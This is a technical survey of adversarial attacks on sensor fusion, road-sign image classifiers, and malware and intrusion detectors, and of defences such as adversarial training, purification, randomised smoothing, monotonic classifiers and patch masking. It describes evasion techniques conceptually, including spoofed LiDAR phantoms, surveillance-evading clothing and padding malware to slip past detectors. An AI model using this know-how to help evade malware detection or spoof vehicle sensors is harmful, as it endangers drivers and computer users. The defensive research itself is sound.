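In early fusion, a model combines the data before it detects anything. In late fusion, each sensor has its own detector and the system compares their results. One common rule projects the LiDAR detector's box, *b*_L, onto the camera image and accepts a match with the camera's box, *b*_C, if

IoU(Proj(*b*_L), *b*_C) > τ.

IoU is the area where the two boxes overlap divided by the total area they cover, and τ is a threshold. This kind of fusion cannot make it harder both to create false objects and to hide real ones, because the difficulty of each attack depends on how the system treats unmatched boxes. If the system discards them, an attacker has to fool both sensors to create a false object but only one to hide a real object. If it keeps them, the reverse is true.

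Khan and colleagues treat the fusion software itself as a target. They found only seven papers on attacks against fusion systems, and several interfered with just one sensor. One attack changed only the LiDAR data but placed the false points where they fit the camera image. Researchers who demonstrate an attack on a single sensor often recommend fusion as the defence without testing it. Only 15 of the 48 studies included real-world tests.

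To show the danger, Khan and colleagues added a phantom pedestrian to a recorded street scene by pasting a picture of a pedestrian into the camera image and placing a matching cluster of LiDAR points at the same location. The model detected a pedestrian there with a confidence score of 0.74, compared with 0.43 for a real car, though the researchers attribute the car's lower score to its distance.

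The experiment is weaker evidence than the scores suggest. The team assumed that an attacker could produce the false data and did not model camera filters, the weakening of the laser beam with distance or the exact timing of false LiDAR pulses. They call the model a fusion version of PointPillars but elsewhere list PointPillars among the detectors that use only LiDAR points, so it is unclear how much the pasted picture contributed. The test supports only the limited conclusion that agreement between sensors does not prove an object exists if one attacker can influence both.

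Physical objects can also influence several sensors, sometimes without precise timing. Researchers have made objects that interfere with cameras, LiDAR and radar together, and clothing that evades both visible-light and thermal surveillance cameras. Dela Cruz and colleagues describe a heated version of this clothing that the wearer can switch on when needed, so a guard who watched the wearer pass several cameras earlier in the day might have seen nothing unusual.

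### Malware and network traffic

Attacks on malware and intrusion detectors involve no physical sensor, but they face a constraint that digital attacks on images do not. Almost any array of pixel values is a valid image, so an attacker can calculate a change and apply it directly. A malware detector usually works on features of a program, such as the system functions it calls, so the attacker needs a program that has the right features and still does its damage.

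Researchers call the set of real programs the problem space and the set of possible feature lists the feature space. Computing a program's features is easy, but finding a program with a given feature list is hard. *Tarallo* (2025), which presents an attack on malware detectors, notes that some feature lists match no working program. An attack that succeeds on a feature list may therefore be impossible to carry out with a real program.

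Cortellazzi, Quiring and colleagues (2025), in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space [Extended Version]*, set out four conditions for a real attack, extending work led by their co-author Pierazzi:

- Available transformations: the attacker must have some way to make the change, such as inserting code.
- Preserved semantics: the altered program must still do what the attacker wants.
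- Plausibility: the result must not look obviously wrong to someone who inspects it.
- Robustness to preprocessing: the change must survive any cleaning that happens before the detector runs, such as the removal of unused code.

Changes to a real program also have side effects. Code inserted for the sake of one feature usually brings others with it, so the features of the altered program *z′* are

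*g*(*z′*) = *g*(*z*) + δ + η,

where δ is the change the attacker wanted and η is everything else that came with it. *Out of Sync, Out of Sight* (2026), which concerns intrusion detection in industrial networks, gives these constraints as the reason why success rates measured on features alone are too high. For some combinations of program and detector, no working variant may evade detection, and *Phantomware* (2026) makes the point that no algorithm, however clever, can then find one.

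Such cases exist, but defenders cannot count on them. Cortellazzi and colleagues took less than two minutes on average to turn a malicious Android app into a variant that evaded a hardened detector. Attacks on Android detectors commonly transplant code from harmless apps, according to *REPLICANT* (2026). Because the code comes from real programs, it is plausible and known to produce certain features.

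Malware attackers also don't have to keep their changes small, as someone altering an image does. *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* (2025) observes that padding a program with useless material can alter almost any feature that a detector extracts without running the program. Adding material is generally easier than removing something the malware needs, so some defenders use monotonic classifiers, whose malware score never falls when a program gains features.

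Similarly, network attackers can change the gaps between packets or add extra ones, but the packets must still follow the network's rules and carry out the attack. *Out of Sync, Out of Sight* describes a method that makes both changes. The attacker needs to know how the detector calculates its features, but doesn't need to know the detector's model.

The four conditions also apply to a sticker on a road sign. The attacker must be able to print it, drivers must still see an ordinary sign, and the pattern must survive the camera's processing. But meeting these conditions takes different work in each field, and according to *CaFA* (2025), which presents an attack on models that use tabular data, no general technique was known for producing real-world attacks across fields. The defender's checks differ too, since running a suspicious file in isolation has no equivalent for a sticker.

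### Shared effects and shared mechanisms

Attacks that hide objects mostly have only their effect in common. A patch changes how a model responds to a visible object, a laser masks LiDAR echoes and reflective tags alter the radar signal. Software that looks for suspicious patches in images would not detect the laser or the tags, so the road-sign service cannot expect one sensor-level defence to stop attackers from hiding obstacles.

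LiDAR, radar and ultrasonic parking sensors all measure distance from echoes of their own signals, so an attacker who fakes an object by transmitting false echoes has to imitate those signals and their timing. Manufacturers can make this harder by varying the signal unpredictably, and Zhang and colleagues describe LiDARs and radars that do so. Each type of sensor needs its own hardware for this. Varying the signal does not protect against a patch in front of a camera, which sends out no signal to imitate, or against a physical object that returns a real echo. Stronger attacks have also succeeded against some of the newer LiDARs.

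Attacks that overwhelm a sensor work in partly the same way across sensor types. Strong light, radio jamming and loud ultrasound all deliver more energy than the sensor can handle, so a monitor could look for signs of saturation in each. The monitor could warn the vehicle that a sensor had failed, but could not recover the lost data.

Attacks that change an object's class often exploit the same weakness in the trained model, not in the sensor. Small, carefully chosen changes to the input can alter the output whether the model processes images, speech or Wi-Fi signals. *Adversarial Attacks in Multimodal Systems* (Kapoor, Pradhan and colleagues, 2025) reports an attack on speech recognition that made any recording produce a transcript of the attacker's choice. Defenders can therefore reuse adversarial training across kinds of data, and researchers have already proposed it for models that locate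 people or devices by Wi-Fi. Defenders still have to choose a separate perturbation budget for each kind of data, because a barely visible change in an image has no direct equivalent in a radio signal.

Black-box attackers may also learn from a model's answers in different applications. FAKEBOB, an attack on speech systems, used those answers to improve its recordings, much as the attacker in the road-sign example improved a pattern. A defence that watches for long runs of similar queries could in principle protect both services, if it had a suitable way to measure similarity between recordings.

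Planted triggers have the clearest common mechanism. An attacker who plants a trigger through poisoned data has to get examples into the training set, whether the trigger is a traffic cone, a reflection in a photograph or background noise. A company that controls the training set can record where examples come from, whichever sensor produced them, and limit the influence of any one source.

Physical attacks on vehicles and surveillance systems often have to affect tracking or prediction as well as the sensors. This usually requires an error that lasts for several frames and follows a believable path. Checks for consistency over time and between sensors look for errors that fail to do this, so they can cover attacks that affect sensors in unrelated ways. They are less useful to the road-sign service when a customer uploads a single photograph, because there is no earlier frame or second sensor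 to compare it with.

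## Defending against altered inputs of unforeseen kinds

When a customer uploads a single photograph to the road-sign service, the model's only input is the pixel values. An attacker can add faint noise, shift the colours or bend a sign's outline by a pixel or two, and a person will still see a stop sign. The company can train its model on the kinds of change it knows about, but attackers may use others, so the company also needs to know how well a model that resists familiar changes will resist unfamiliar ones.

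### Adversarial training

Adversarial training is the most widely used defence against altered inputs. Gonçalves, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation*, write it as a minimisation wrapped around a maximisation:

min over *θ* of E [ max over *δ* in *S* of *L*(*f*(*x* + *δ*; *θ*), *y*) ].

Here *x* is a training image, *y* its correct label, *θ* the model's parameters and *L* the loss. *S* is the set of changes that the perturbation budget allows, and E is the average over the training data. The inner maximisation represents the attack: it finds the allowed change *δ* that most increases the current model's loss. The outer minimisation is the defence, which adjusts *θ* to keep the loss low even under that change.

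In practice, PGD takes perhaps ten steps towards a damaging change for each batch of images, and the training algorithm then updates the model on the altered images. PGD finds a bad change but not necessarily the worst one, so a low training loss does not prove that the model will resist other attacks within the budget. Each step also takes about as much computation as an ordinary training update, so ten steps per batch increase the computation needed for training roughly elevenfold.

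If *S* contains only small changes to each pixel value, the formula does not reward the model for recognising a sign whose outline has moved.

### Training on several kinds of change

An obvious remedy is to put more kinds of change into training. Suppose the defender knows *k* kinds, with sets *S*₁ to *Sₖ*. Tramèr and Boneh (2019) studied two ways to combine them:

- Average: E [ (1/*k*) Σᵢ max over *δ* in *Sᵢ* of *L* ]. The model learns from all *k* altered versions of each image.
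- Maximum: E [ max over *i* of max over *δ* in *Sᵢ* of *L* ]. The model learns only from the version that it currently gets most wrong.

Training on the average loss across attacks lets a model make up for weakness against one attack with strength against another. Training on the maximum loss avoids this, but can focus mostly on whichever attack is hardest. In the method of Maini, Wong and Kolter (2020), each step of the attack tries a move under every measure of size and keeps the most damaging one, so a single altered image can combine several kinds of change.

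Neither approach avoids a trade-off. The figures below are the percentages of CIFAR-10 images that each model classified correctly. They come from *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi, 2020), as reproduced in *Adversarial Training on Purification (AToP)* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2024). The ℓ∞ attack could change each value by up to 8/255, the ℓ₂ attack could change the whole image by a straight-line distance of up to 1, and StAdv shifts pixels slightly instead of recolouring them. The last column gives the lowest of the three scores under attack.

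| Model trained against | No attack | ℓ∞ | ℓ₂ | StAdv | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 94.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| ℓ∞ | 86.8 | 49.0 | 19.2 | 4.8 | 4.8 |
| ℓ₂ | 85.0 | 39.5 | 47.8 | 7.8 | 7.8 |
| StAdv | 86.2 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 53.9 | 0.1 |
| All | 84.0 | 25.7 | 30.5 | 40.0 | 25.7 |

Each specialist does best against the attack it was trained on. The two pixel-value attacks overlap somewhat, so training on ℓ₂ also helps against ℓ∞, but training on StAdv gives almost no protection against either. The model trained on all the attacks has some protection against each, but it scores below the matching specialist by 23 points on ℓ∞, 17 on ℓ₂ and 14 on StAdv.

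An attacker who can choose the attack for each image will choose one that works. The relevant figure is therefore union accuracy, the share of images that a model classifies correctly under every attack in the set. It can never exceed the model's lowest accuracy against a single attack, and it is usually lower because different attacks succeed on different images. Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2022), in *Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks*, report one model with accuracies of 28.7%, 33.3%, 64.5% and 67.5% against four attacks and a union accuracy of 27.8%. Another model's lowest accuracy was 5.8%, and its union accuracy was 2.1%.

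Averages hide this. In the table, the ℓ₂ specialist and the model trained on all three attacks have similar average accuracies across those attacks, 31.7% and 32.1%, but the specialist's union accuracy is at most 7.8%, while the other model's could be as high as 25.7%.

### Tests with attacks left out of training

A model trained on every known attack may still fail against unknown ones. To estimate how well a model would perform against them, researchers leave some known attacks out of training and use them only for testing.

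In *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019) built a test of this kind, ImageNet-UA. They trained 48 models on photographs from 100 classes, each model against one of eight attacks at various strengths. Six of the attacks make up the held-out test: ℓ₁, which limits the sum of all changes; Elastic, which warps the image; JPEG, which alters the compressed form of the image; and Fog, Snow and Gabor, which cover parts of the image with artificial weather or texture. The attacks search for the pattern that does the most damage, and light snow chosen in this way fooled models more effectively than heavy random snow.

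For each attack *A*, the score compares the model with a specialist at six strengths:

UAR(*A*) = 100 × (sum of the model's accuracies) / (sum of the best accuracies from training against *A*).

A score of 50 therefore means that the model was half as accurate as the specialists, not that it got half the images right. The overall score is the mean over the six held-out attacks. An undefended model scored 14.0. The best model trained only on ℓ₂ scored 50.7, although its accuracy on unaltered images fell from 86.7% to 76.8%. Training on both ℓ₂ and ℓ∞ took twice the computation and scored 50.9.

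Training against a stronger version of one attack could even reduce protection against others. When Kang and colleagues raised the ℓ∞ training budget from 8/255 to 32/255, the score against ℓ∞ attacks rose from 82.6 to 88.1, but the score against held-out attacks fell from 42.2 to 31.8. A developer who tested only with ℓ∞ would have chosen the model that did worse against held-out attacks. ℓ₂ training also did little against the Fog attack, a worrying gap for systems that read road signs.

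AugMix, a method that takes less computation, blends random alterations of each training image and uses no attacks. It raised the held-out score of a standard network from 13.2 to 23.2 without reducing its accuracy on unaltered images. It protects much less well than ℓ₂ training, but a company that could not accept ℓ₂ training's ten-point loss of accuracy on ordinary photographs might prefer it.

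*Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* measures the size of a change to an image by LPIPS, a perceptual distance. LPIPS passes the original and altered images through a neural network and compares the network's internal responses, which matches human judgements of similarity better than comparing pixels does. Training against any change within a given perceptual distance raised union accuracy on CIFAR-10 from under 5% to over 20%, and mean accuracy against attacks left out of training from 26% to 49%.

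Those attacks were perhaps less unfamiliar to the model than they sound. Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal point out that the perceptual budget already contains a large portion of the changes that the other attacks make. The model was also weak against perceptual attacks, the kind it was trained on. One version classified only 9.8% of images correctly under a strong perceptual attack with half the perceptual budget used in training.

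*MultiRobustBench* (Dai, Mahloujifar and colleagues, 2023) made a larger comparison of such defences, testing 16 defended models on CIFAR-10 against nine types of attack at 20 strengths each, 180 attacks in all. Like ImageNet-UA, it divides a model's accuracy under each attack by that of a specialist, here a fairly small network trained on that attack. The best model averaged 67.76% of the specialists' accuracy, but on its worst attack no model reached more than 3.30% of the specialist's accuracy.

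Even if the specialist had made no mistakes on that attack, 3.30% would be well below the 10% expected from guessing among ten classes. A model can do worse than chance because the attacker studies it and steers it towards errors, which is impossible with random guesses. All 16 models did worse than guessing in the worst case.

The benchmark also suggests that more resources alone will not fix this. With perceptual training, a million additional synthetic images raised the average but barely changed the worst case. Longer training raised the average but made the model more vulnerable to elastic warping, which lowered the worst case. Larger networks generally did worse than smaller ones on both measures.

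MultiRobustBench admits only models that process inputs in a fixed, non-random way, so it does not cover purification or randomised smoothing. It also uses small images. It is hard to tell whether defences from 2025 and 2026 do better across many attacks, since new work may still test only one kind of change. Chattopadhyay, Basit and colleagues (2025) concluded in *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* that no single mechanism can deal with every attack on image classifiers.

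### Limiting how far features can move

Any change to an input that alters the model's answer, whether through noise, colour or warping, must first alter the internal features from which the model computes that answer. Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal used this fact to bound the damage from attacks that the defender did not foresee.

They split a model into a feature extractor *h* and a final classifier *g*. The variation of *h* under a set of allowed changes *N* is the largest distance between the features of any two allowed versions of an image, averaged over images:

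*V*(*h*, *N*) = E [ max over *x*₁, *x*₂ in *N*(*x*) of ‖*h*(*x*₁) − *h*(*x*₂)‖ ].

Let *S* be the changes used in training and *T* a larger set that the attacker can really use. If the loss changes at most *ρ* times as fast as the classifier's output, and the output at most *σ* times as fast as the features, then

loss under *T* − loss under *S* ≤ *ρσ* · *V*(*h*, *T*).

The worst image in *S* also belongs to *T*, so the distance between its features and those of the worst image in *T* is at most the variation. The two images' losses therefore differ by at most *ρσ* times that distance.

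The defender doesn't know *T* and so cannot measure *V*(*h*, *T*). The argument therefore has to assume that if features move little under *S*, they also move little under *T*. Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal proved that such a link exists for linear feature extractors and the usual pixel-based budgets. For neural networks they had no proof, but measurements from 315 saved versions of their models fitted the assumption for a few pairs of budgets. The link may not hold for a new attack, and even where it does, the bound can be too loose to predict much.

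Still, it suggests a practical method, which is to penalise variation under *S* during training. For a CIFAR-10 model trained on ℓ∞, the penalty raised union accuracy over several attacks from 2.48% to 12.59%, but cut accuracy on unaltered images from 82.83% to 72.91%. If all errors are equally harmful, the penalty reduces total harm only when about half or more of all inputs are attacks, which would be highly unusual for the road-sign service. Combined with one form of perceptual training, the same penalty raised union accuracy from 2.1% to 24.9% and lowered accuracy on unaltered images by only 1.5 points.

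The tests used AutoAttack, a standard bundle of strong attacks, for ℓ∞ and ℓ₂ changes, and one attack each for colour changes and shifted pixels. The finished model is an ordinary network with usable gradients, so these attacks apply to it directly. But the study included no attack designed to exploit the penalty, such as a search for changes outside *S* that move features a lot.

### Plug-in modules

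Other defences also act on features, but do so while the model is running. The developer inserts a small module into an existing network to weaken signals that attacks tend to exploit. The developer assumes that these signals can be distinguished from useful ones inside the network.

Gonçalves and colleagues published one such module, A3, in June 2026. It sits near the end of the network, where the image has become a set of channels that each respond to some pattern. The module selects some of the channels and calculates

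*m* = ln(1 + *s*₂) / ln(1 + *s*₁),

where *s*₁ is the total strength of all channels and *s*₂ that of the selected ones. It then multiplies the selected channels by 1 − *m* and the rest by *m*. During training, a second copy of the signals goes through the same calculation with the sign reversed, which amplifies what the module would otherwise weaken. The training procedure rewards the network when the weakened version gives better answers than the amplified one.

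With adversarial training on CIFAR-10, A3 raised a small network's accuracy under AutoAttack from 44.28% to 47.28% and lowered its accuracy on unaltered images by less than a percentage point. It added only about 2% to the number of parameters. Gonçalves and colleagues compared A3 with seven earlier modules, two of them from 2025 and 2026, and A3 performed better in most comparisons.

The gain looks much larger under a weaker attack. With 20 steps of PGD, accuracy rose from 49.12% to 58.66%, over nine points instead of three. With the module switched off after training, the network scored 46.72% under AutoAttack, so most of the three-point gain came from the changed training and only about half a point from running the module.

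Some defences inside a network have failed because they hid gradients instead of removing weaknesses. One was defensive distillation, which trains a network on another network's softened outputs. Chattopadhyay and colleagues report the original claim that it cut the success rate of attacks from 95% to under 0.5% by shrinking the gradients that attackers follow by a factor of 10³⁰. The Carlini-Wagner attack later defeated it. Gonçalves and colleagues checked A3 for the usual signs of hidden gradients and found none. Attacks grew stronger with more steps and larger budgets, as they should, and attacks with access to gradients beat one without it.

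However, the tests did not include an attack designed against A3 itself, such as one that aims to make the module select the wrong channels. Every attack also used the ℓ∞ budget. A3 may modestly improve defence against a familiar kind of change, but the tests did not measure its effect on unforeseen ones.

### Cleaning the input first

Purification leaves the classifier alone and processes each image before the classifier receives it. The method of Lin and colleagues has three stages, so that the final answer is *y* = *f*(*g*(*t*(*x*))):

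1. A random transformation *t* adds noise to the image and blanks out small squares.
2. A generative model *g*, trained to restore damaged pictures, fills in what is missing.
3. An ordinary classifier *f* labels the restored picture.

An attack usually depends on a precise arrangement of small changes. Adding noise and blanking out parts of the image disrupt that arrangement, whichever algorithm produced it. The defence assumes that enough of the real picture survives for the generative model to restore it, and that the model does not restore the attack as well. To make restoring the attack less likely, Lin and colleagues kept the classifier fixed and further trained the generative model on attacked images, with a penalty whenever the classifier mislabelled the restored version.

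On the three attacks in the table above, the purified model scored 71.2%, 73.4% and 56.4%, higher than the specialist trained on each attack, and it classified 89.1% of unaltered images correctly. DiffPure, an earlier method that restores images with a diffusion model (the kind of model behind many image generators), scored 70.0%, 70.9% and 55.0%. Lin and colleagues tested on 512 images, so chance could move a score by about four points in either direction and may account for the small lead over DiffPure. The lead over adversarial training on ℓ∞ and ℓ₂ is far too large to be due to chance.

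It is less clear whether the defence would survive a determined attacker. Since *t* is random, the gradient points in a different direction each time, so an attack that follows a single gradient will do badly even if the defence isn't robust. Lin and colleagues averaged the gradient over many random draws to deal with this. In some tests they also replaced the generative model's gradient with a crude approximation, which treats the model as though it returned the image unchanged. An attacker with more computing power could calculate the true gradient.

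Accuracy varied considerably with the test. One variant, which rebuilds every pixel, kept 72.07% accuracy under 20 steps of PGD with an ℓ∞ budget, but 41.60% with an ℓ₂ budget under a protocol that Lee and Kim proposed in 2023 for evaluating purification. The variant that Lin and colleagues preferred fell from 84.57% to 68.75%. Because the budgets differ, the stricter protocol may not account for the whole drop, but purification scores deserve more suspicion than those of ordinary networks.

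Heavier disruption also removes more of the picture. The variant that rebuilds every pixel classified about 80% of unaltered images correctly, compared with 90% for the preferred variant. In a photograph of a distant speed limit sign, the digits might cover only a few pixels, and a generative model filling in a blanked-out 3 could plausibly draw an 8.

### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing also adds noise, but it takes a vote instead of restoring the image. The system makes many copies of an image, adds different random noise to each, classifies them all and returns the most common answer. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) proved how far an attacker can alter the image without changing that answer.

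Suppose the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation *σ*, and that the leading class wins with probability *p* > ½. The certified radius, measured in ℓ₂ distance, is

*R* = *σ* · Φ⁻¹(*p*),

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into the corresponding number of standard deviations. Moving the image by a distance *r* moves the whole cloud of noisy copies with it. Even for the least favourable classifier, the winning probability falls no lower than Φ(Φ⁻¹(*p*) − *r*/*σ*), which stays above one half as long as *r* is less than *R*.

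With *σ* = 0.25 and *p* = 0.99, the radius is 0.25 × 2.33, or about 0.58. Adaptive attacks are no threat inside it. (The system has to estimate *p* from a finite number of copies, so it can give the certificate only with high confidence.)

The radius is small by other measures. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, and changing each of them by ε moves the image a distance of ε√3072, or about 55ε. A radius of 0.58 therefore guarantees protection only up to about 2.7/255 per value, a third of the usual ℓ∞ budget. For a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, which has 150,528 values, the same radius covers less than half of one colour step per value. A shift of one pixel can far exceed the radius. If a vertical black-and-white edge runs the full height of a 32-pixel image, moving it sideways by one pixel changes 96 values from 0 to 1, a distance of 9.8.

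More noise increases the radius only if the model can still recognise the noisy picture. The method has to run the classifier many times for every image, which is perhaps more practical for a service that processes uploads than for a moving car. The proof is valuable against the changes it covers, but it does not cover most unforeseen kinds.

### Monotonic malware classifiers

Many otherwise different attacks on malware detectors share a step that attacks on photographs lack, which is to add harmless-looking content. A monotonic classifier makes this step useless. Describe a program by features *x*₁ to *xₙ*, such as which system functions it calls, and let *f* be its malware score. The classifier must satisfy

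*f*(*x*) ≤ *f*(*x′*) whenever *xᵢ* ≤ *x′ᵢ* for every *i*.

If a program scores above the malware threshold, no addition can bring it back below. Like a certificate, this guarantee holds even against an attacker who knows the whole model. It is not limited to a radius of changes, so it holds however much the attacker adds.

A simple malware classifier might add 3 points for encrypting a user's files, subtract half a point for each familiar software library, and flag any program that scores above 1. Ransomware with a score of 3 evades detection if its author adds five familiar libraries, which lower the score to 0.5. A monotonic version of the classifier cannot subtract points, so the score stays at 3. Developers can impose the same condition on decision trees and neural networks.

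However, a monotonic classifier cannot use evidence that a program is harmless. Backup programs encrypt files, as some malware does. An ordinary classifier might still classify a backup program as harmless because it contains familiar libraries or a trusted publisher's signature, but a monotonic one must ignore these. To avoid flagging the backup program, the developer must raise the detection threshold, which makes the classifier miss some malware. Incer, Theodorides, Afroz and Wagner (2018) tested a monotonic classifier on more than a million programs. It detected 62% of newer malware while wrongly flagging 1% of harmless programs. Its detection rate was about 13% lower than an unrestricted classifier's.

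That is a large sacrifice for a product's only detector. It is more reasonable for one detector among several, where the others catch ordinary malware and the monotonic one catches malware padded with harmless content. Microsoft announced in 2019 that it had added monotonic models to its Defender security service. This is evidence that a large vendor found the sacrifice acceptable, but a company's account of its own product cannot replace a controlled comparison of how much evasion the models prevented.

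The guarantee also depends on the features. Padding a file increases its size but lowers the proportion that is encrypted, so an attacker can still use padding to evade a classifier that is monotonic in that proportion. The developer has to choose features that additions can only increase, and may have to give up some of the most informative ones.

Attackers can also hide features instead of adding them. They can compress or encrypt the harmful code so that its features disappear until the program runs, or replace a suspicious system call with a less familiar one that does the same job. Some of these methods are old and easy to use, so the defence may add less to the attacker's difficulty than the guarantee suggests. But they change the working parts of the malware, which can break it, and compression leaves traces that a detector can count as suspicious. Harmless programs sometimes compress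 their code too, so counting those traces brings back some of the false alarms.

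## Defending against physical patches and false sensor signals

Attackers who alter physical objects or sensor signals face limits that attackers who submit digital images can avoid. Tape on a road sign covers part of the sign and none of its surroundings. A laser aimed at a LiDAR leaves the camera image unchanged, and a projector beside the road affects only the frames recorded while the vehicle passes. Defenders can use these limits by covering parts of an image until the altered part is hidden, or by comparing one sensor's data with earlier data, with data from other sensors and with what is physically possible.

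### Masking a patch whose position is unknown

If the company knew where a patch was, it could cover the patch and classify the rest of the picture. *PatchCleanser* (Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2021) does this without knowing the position, and works with any image classifier. It uses a set of opaque masks, arranged so that at least one covers the whole patch wherever the attacker puts it.

Suppose the image is *n* pixels wide, the patch is at most *p* pixels wide, and there are *k* mask positions along each side. The spacing *s* between masks and the width *m* of each mask are

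*s* = ⌈(*n* − *p* + 1) / *k*⌉ and *m* = *p* + *s* − 1,

where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. For a 224-pixel image, a 32-pixel patch and six positions, the masks are 33 pixels apart and 64 pixels wide. A patch that sticks out to the right of one mask then lies entirely under the next. This gives 6 × 6 = 36 masks, each of which hides about 8% of the picture to remove a patch that covers 2%.

The method, called double masking, has four steps:

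1. Classify the image 36 times, each time under a different mask. If all the answers agree, return that answer.
2. If they disagree, record the majority answer and every mask that produced a different one.
3. Keep one of these minority masks in place and add each of the 36 masks to it in turn. If all the resulting answers agree, return that answer. Otherwise, try the next minority mask.
4. If no minority mask passes this test, return the majority answer.

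Suppose a patch makes the road-sign model classify a stop sign as a speed limit. When one mask covers the patch, the model answers "stop", but the other 35 masks leave some of the patch visible, and the model answers "speed limit". A majority vote would return the wrong answer. In the second round, the mask over the patch stays in place, so the patch cannot affect the answers. All 36 are "stop", so the system returns "stop".

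The proof requires the model *f* to classify the clean image *x* correctly under every pair of masks:

*f*(*x* with masks *m*₀ and *m*₁) = *y* for all *m*₀ and *m*₁, where *y* is the correct label.

Let *M* be a mask that covers the patch. Under *M*, the attacked image is identical to the clean one, so the model answers correctly. The system could return a wrong answer in only three ways, and *M* rules out all of them:

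- All first-round answers are wrong and agree. This cannot happen, because *M* produces the correct answer.
- A wrong minority answer passes the second round. This cannot happen either, because *M* is also one of the second masks and produces the correct answer, which breaks the agreement.
- The system returns a wrong majority answer in step 4. In that case *M*'s correct answer was in the minority. With the patch hidden, every second mask would have confirmed it, and the system would have returned it in step 3.

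The argument holds even if the attacker knows the model, the masks and the procedure. But it assumes that the patch is no larger than the defender planned for, and that there is only one unless the defender has prepared masks for several. Checking the condition requires a clean image with a known label, so the company can check it on test photographs but not on a customer's upload, which may already contain a patch. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that meet the condition, and accuracy under any attack within these limits cannot fall below it.

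### How much masking can guarantee

Xiang and colleagues tested the method on ImageNet, a set of photographs in 1,000 classes. With a vision transformer, a common type of image model, the method classified 83.9% of unaltered photographs correctly, compared with 84.8% for the same model without masking. The method certified 62.1% of photographs against a square patch covering 2% of the image. The best earlier method certified 26.0% and classified 54.6% of unaltered photographs correctly.

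The guarantee weakens as the attacker's options grow.

| What the attacker may add to the image | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|
| One square, 1% of the image | 66.4% |
| One square, 2% | 62.1% |
| One square, 8% | 46.1% |
| One square, 25% | 20.5% |
| One rectangle of any shape, up to 1% | 49.8% |
| Two squares, 1% each | 45.8% |

The last two figures come from a sample of 500 images, of which the method certified 68.2% against a single square patch covering 1% of the image. Preparing for an unknown rectangular shape lowered that share by about 18 points, and preparing for a second patch lowered it by about 22. Defending against two patches also takes far more computation, because the defender has to try pairs of masks instead of single masks.

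Even with one patch, the method took 672 milliseconds per image. A car at 100 km/h travels about 19 metres in that time. With fewer, larger masks it took 79 milliseconds but certified only 44.3% of images. The delay matters less for the company's upload service, which doesn't control a vehicle.

Road signs are harder to protect than most photographs. *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training* (2026) describes tests of PatchCleanser on GTSRB, a set of German traffic-sign photographs, with a patch covering 2.4% of the image. PatchCleanser certified only 1.7% and 4.8% of images with two ordinarily trained networks, because the networks often misclassified masked signs. A mask over the first digit of a speed limit can remove the only difference between 30 and 80, whereas a dog is still recognisable with one leg hidden.

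Training the networks on masked images raised the certified shares to 53.5% and 60.0%, and lowered the defended system's accuracy on unaltered images by only 0.6 and 2.4 points. The experimenters also tested actual patches optimised against the undefended networks. The original PatchCleanser did slightly worse than no defence, at 72.8% compared with 76.1% for one network and 74.6% compared with 76.6% for the other. With the new training, the defended networks reached 80.9% and 85.7%.

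These results are encouraging for the road-sign service, although the experimenters trained each network once, used 2,000 of the 12,630 test images and applied every patch digitally. The size limit is a larger worry, because if a 75 cm wide sign nearly fills a photograph, 2.4% of the image is a square less than 12 cm across. Masking doesn't stop an attacker from using a bigger sticker, though someone is more likely to notice and remove it. The guarantee also wouldn't cover coloured light over the whole sign.

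Photographs of real streets often contain several signs. *PatchDEMUX* (2025) extends double masking to such images by treating each possible label as a separate yes-or-no question.

Other methods guarantee only that the system will either answer correctly or issue a warning, which is easier to prove. In Xiang and colleagues' comparison, one of these methods, Minority Reports, certified up to 74.3% of ImageNet photographs in this weaker sense, with some loss of accuracy on unaltered photographs. An attacker can make such a system issue warnings constantly, which is a serious problem for a vehicle with no driver to take over. *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems* (2025) adds tests with actual patches to the proofs. At least one of the warning systems it compares had a success ratio above 80% for every combination of dataset and patch size.

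### Filters for object detectors

An object detector has to locate objects as well as name them. Protecting one with simple image filters takes little computing power, but comes with no proof of robustness. In *Revisiting Adversarial Perception Attacks and Defense Methods on Autonomous Driving Systems*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested several filters on OpenPilot, a driver-assistance system with public code. They placed patches over the car ahead in recorded video and measured how much the system's estimate of the distance to that car changed.

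For cars within 20 metres, the strongest attack caused an average error of 34 metres. Median blurring, which replaces each pixel with the median of its neighbours, reduced this only to 26 metres, while random resizing and padding reduced it to 5 metres. But for cars 60 to 80 metres away, where the attack alone caused an error of about 8 metres, resizing and padding produced an error of 21 metres in the opposite direction. It did this even when the only "attack" was weak random noise, so it would also cause errors when nobody was attacking.

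The stop-sign results give little reason to trust median blurring against an attacker who has studied it. The filter raised a detector's average precision, a combined measure of missed and false detections, from 70% to 95% under random noise. However, Auto-PGD, usually one of the strongest attacks, left the undefended detector at 95%. A calculated attack should do at least as much damage as random noise of similar size, so Auto-PGD was probably badly suited to the task.

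### Checks over time and against physics

Masking does not remove false LiDAR points or other false sensor signals. Consistency checks address these by flagging combinations of measurements that a real object would not produce.

One check compares an object's class with its movement. *That Person Moves Like a Car* (Man, Muller and colleagues, 2023) presents PercepGuard, which tracks how an object's outline changes position and shape across camera frames and raises an alarm if the movement does not fit the class. An attacker who makes a car look like a pedestrian must also make its outline move like a pedestrian's. PercepGuard makes this harder still by taking into account the speed of the vehicle carrying the camera.

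On real and simulated driving data, PercepGuard detected 99% of attacks by opponents who knew about the check, with a false-alarm rate of 5%. In physical experiments with patches shown on a screen or projected, it detected 96%. These are strong results against adaptive attacks. But if the 5% applies to each tracked object, a car that passes 200 objects an hour would get ten false alarms an hour. The check would also not catch a stop sign misread as a speed limit sign, because both kinds of sign stand still.

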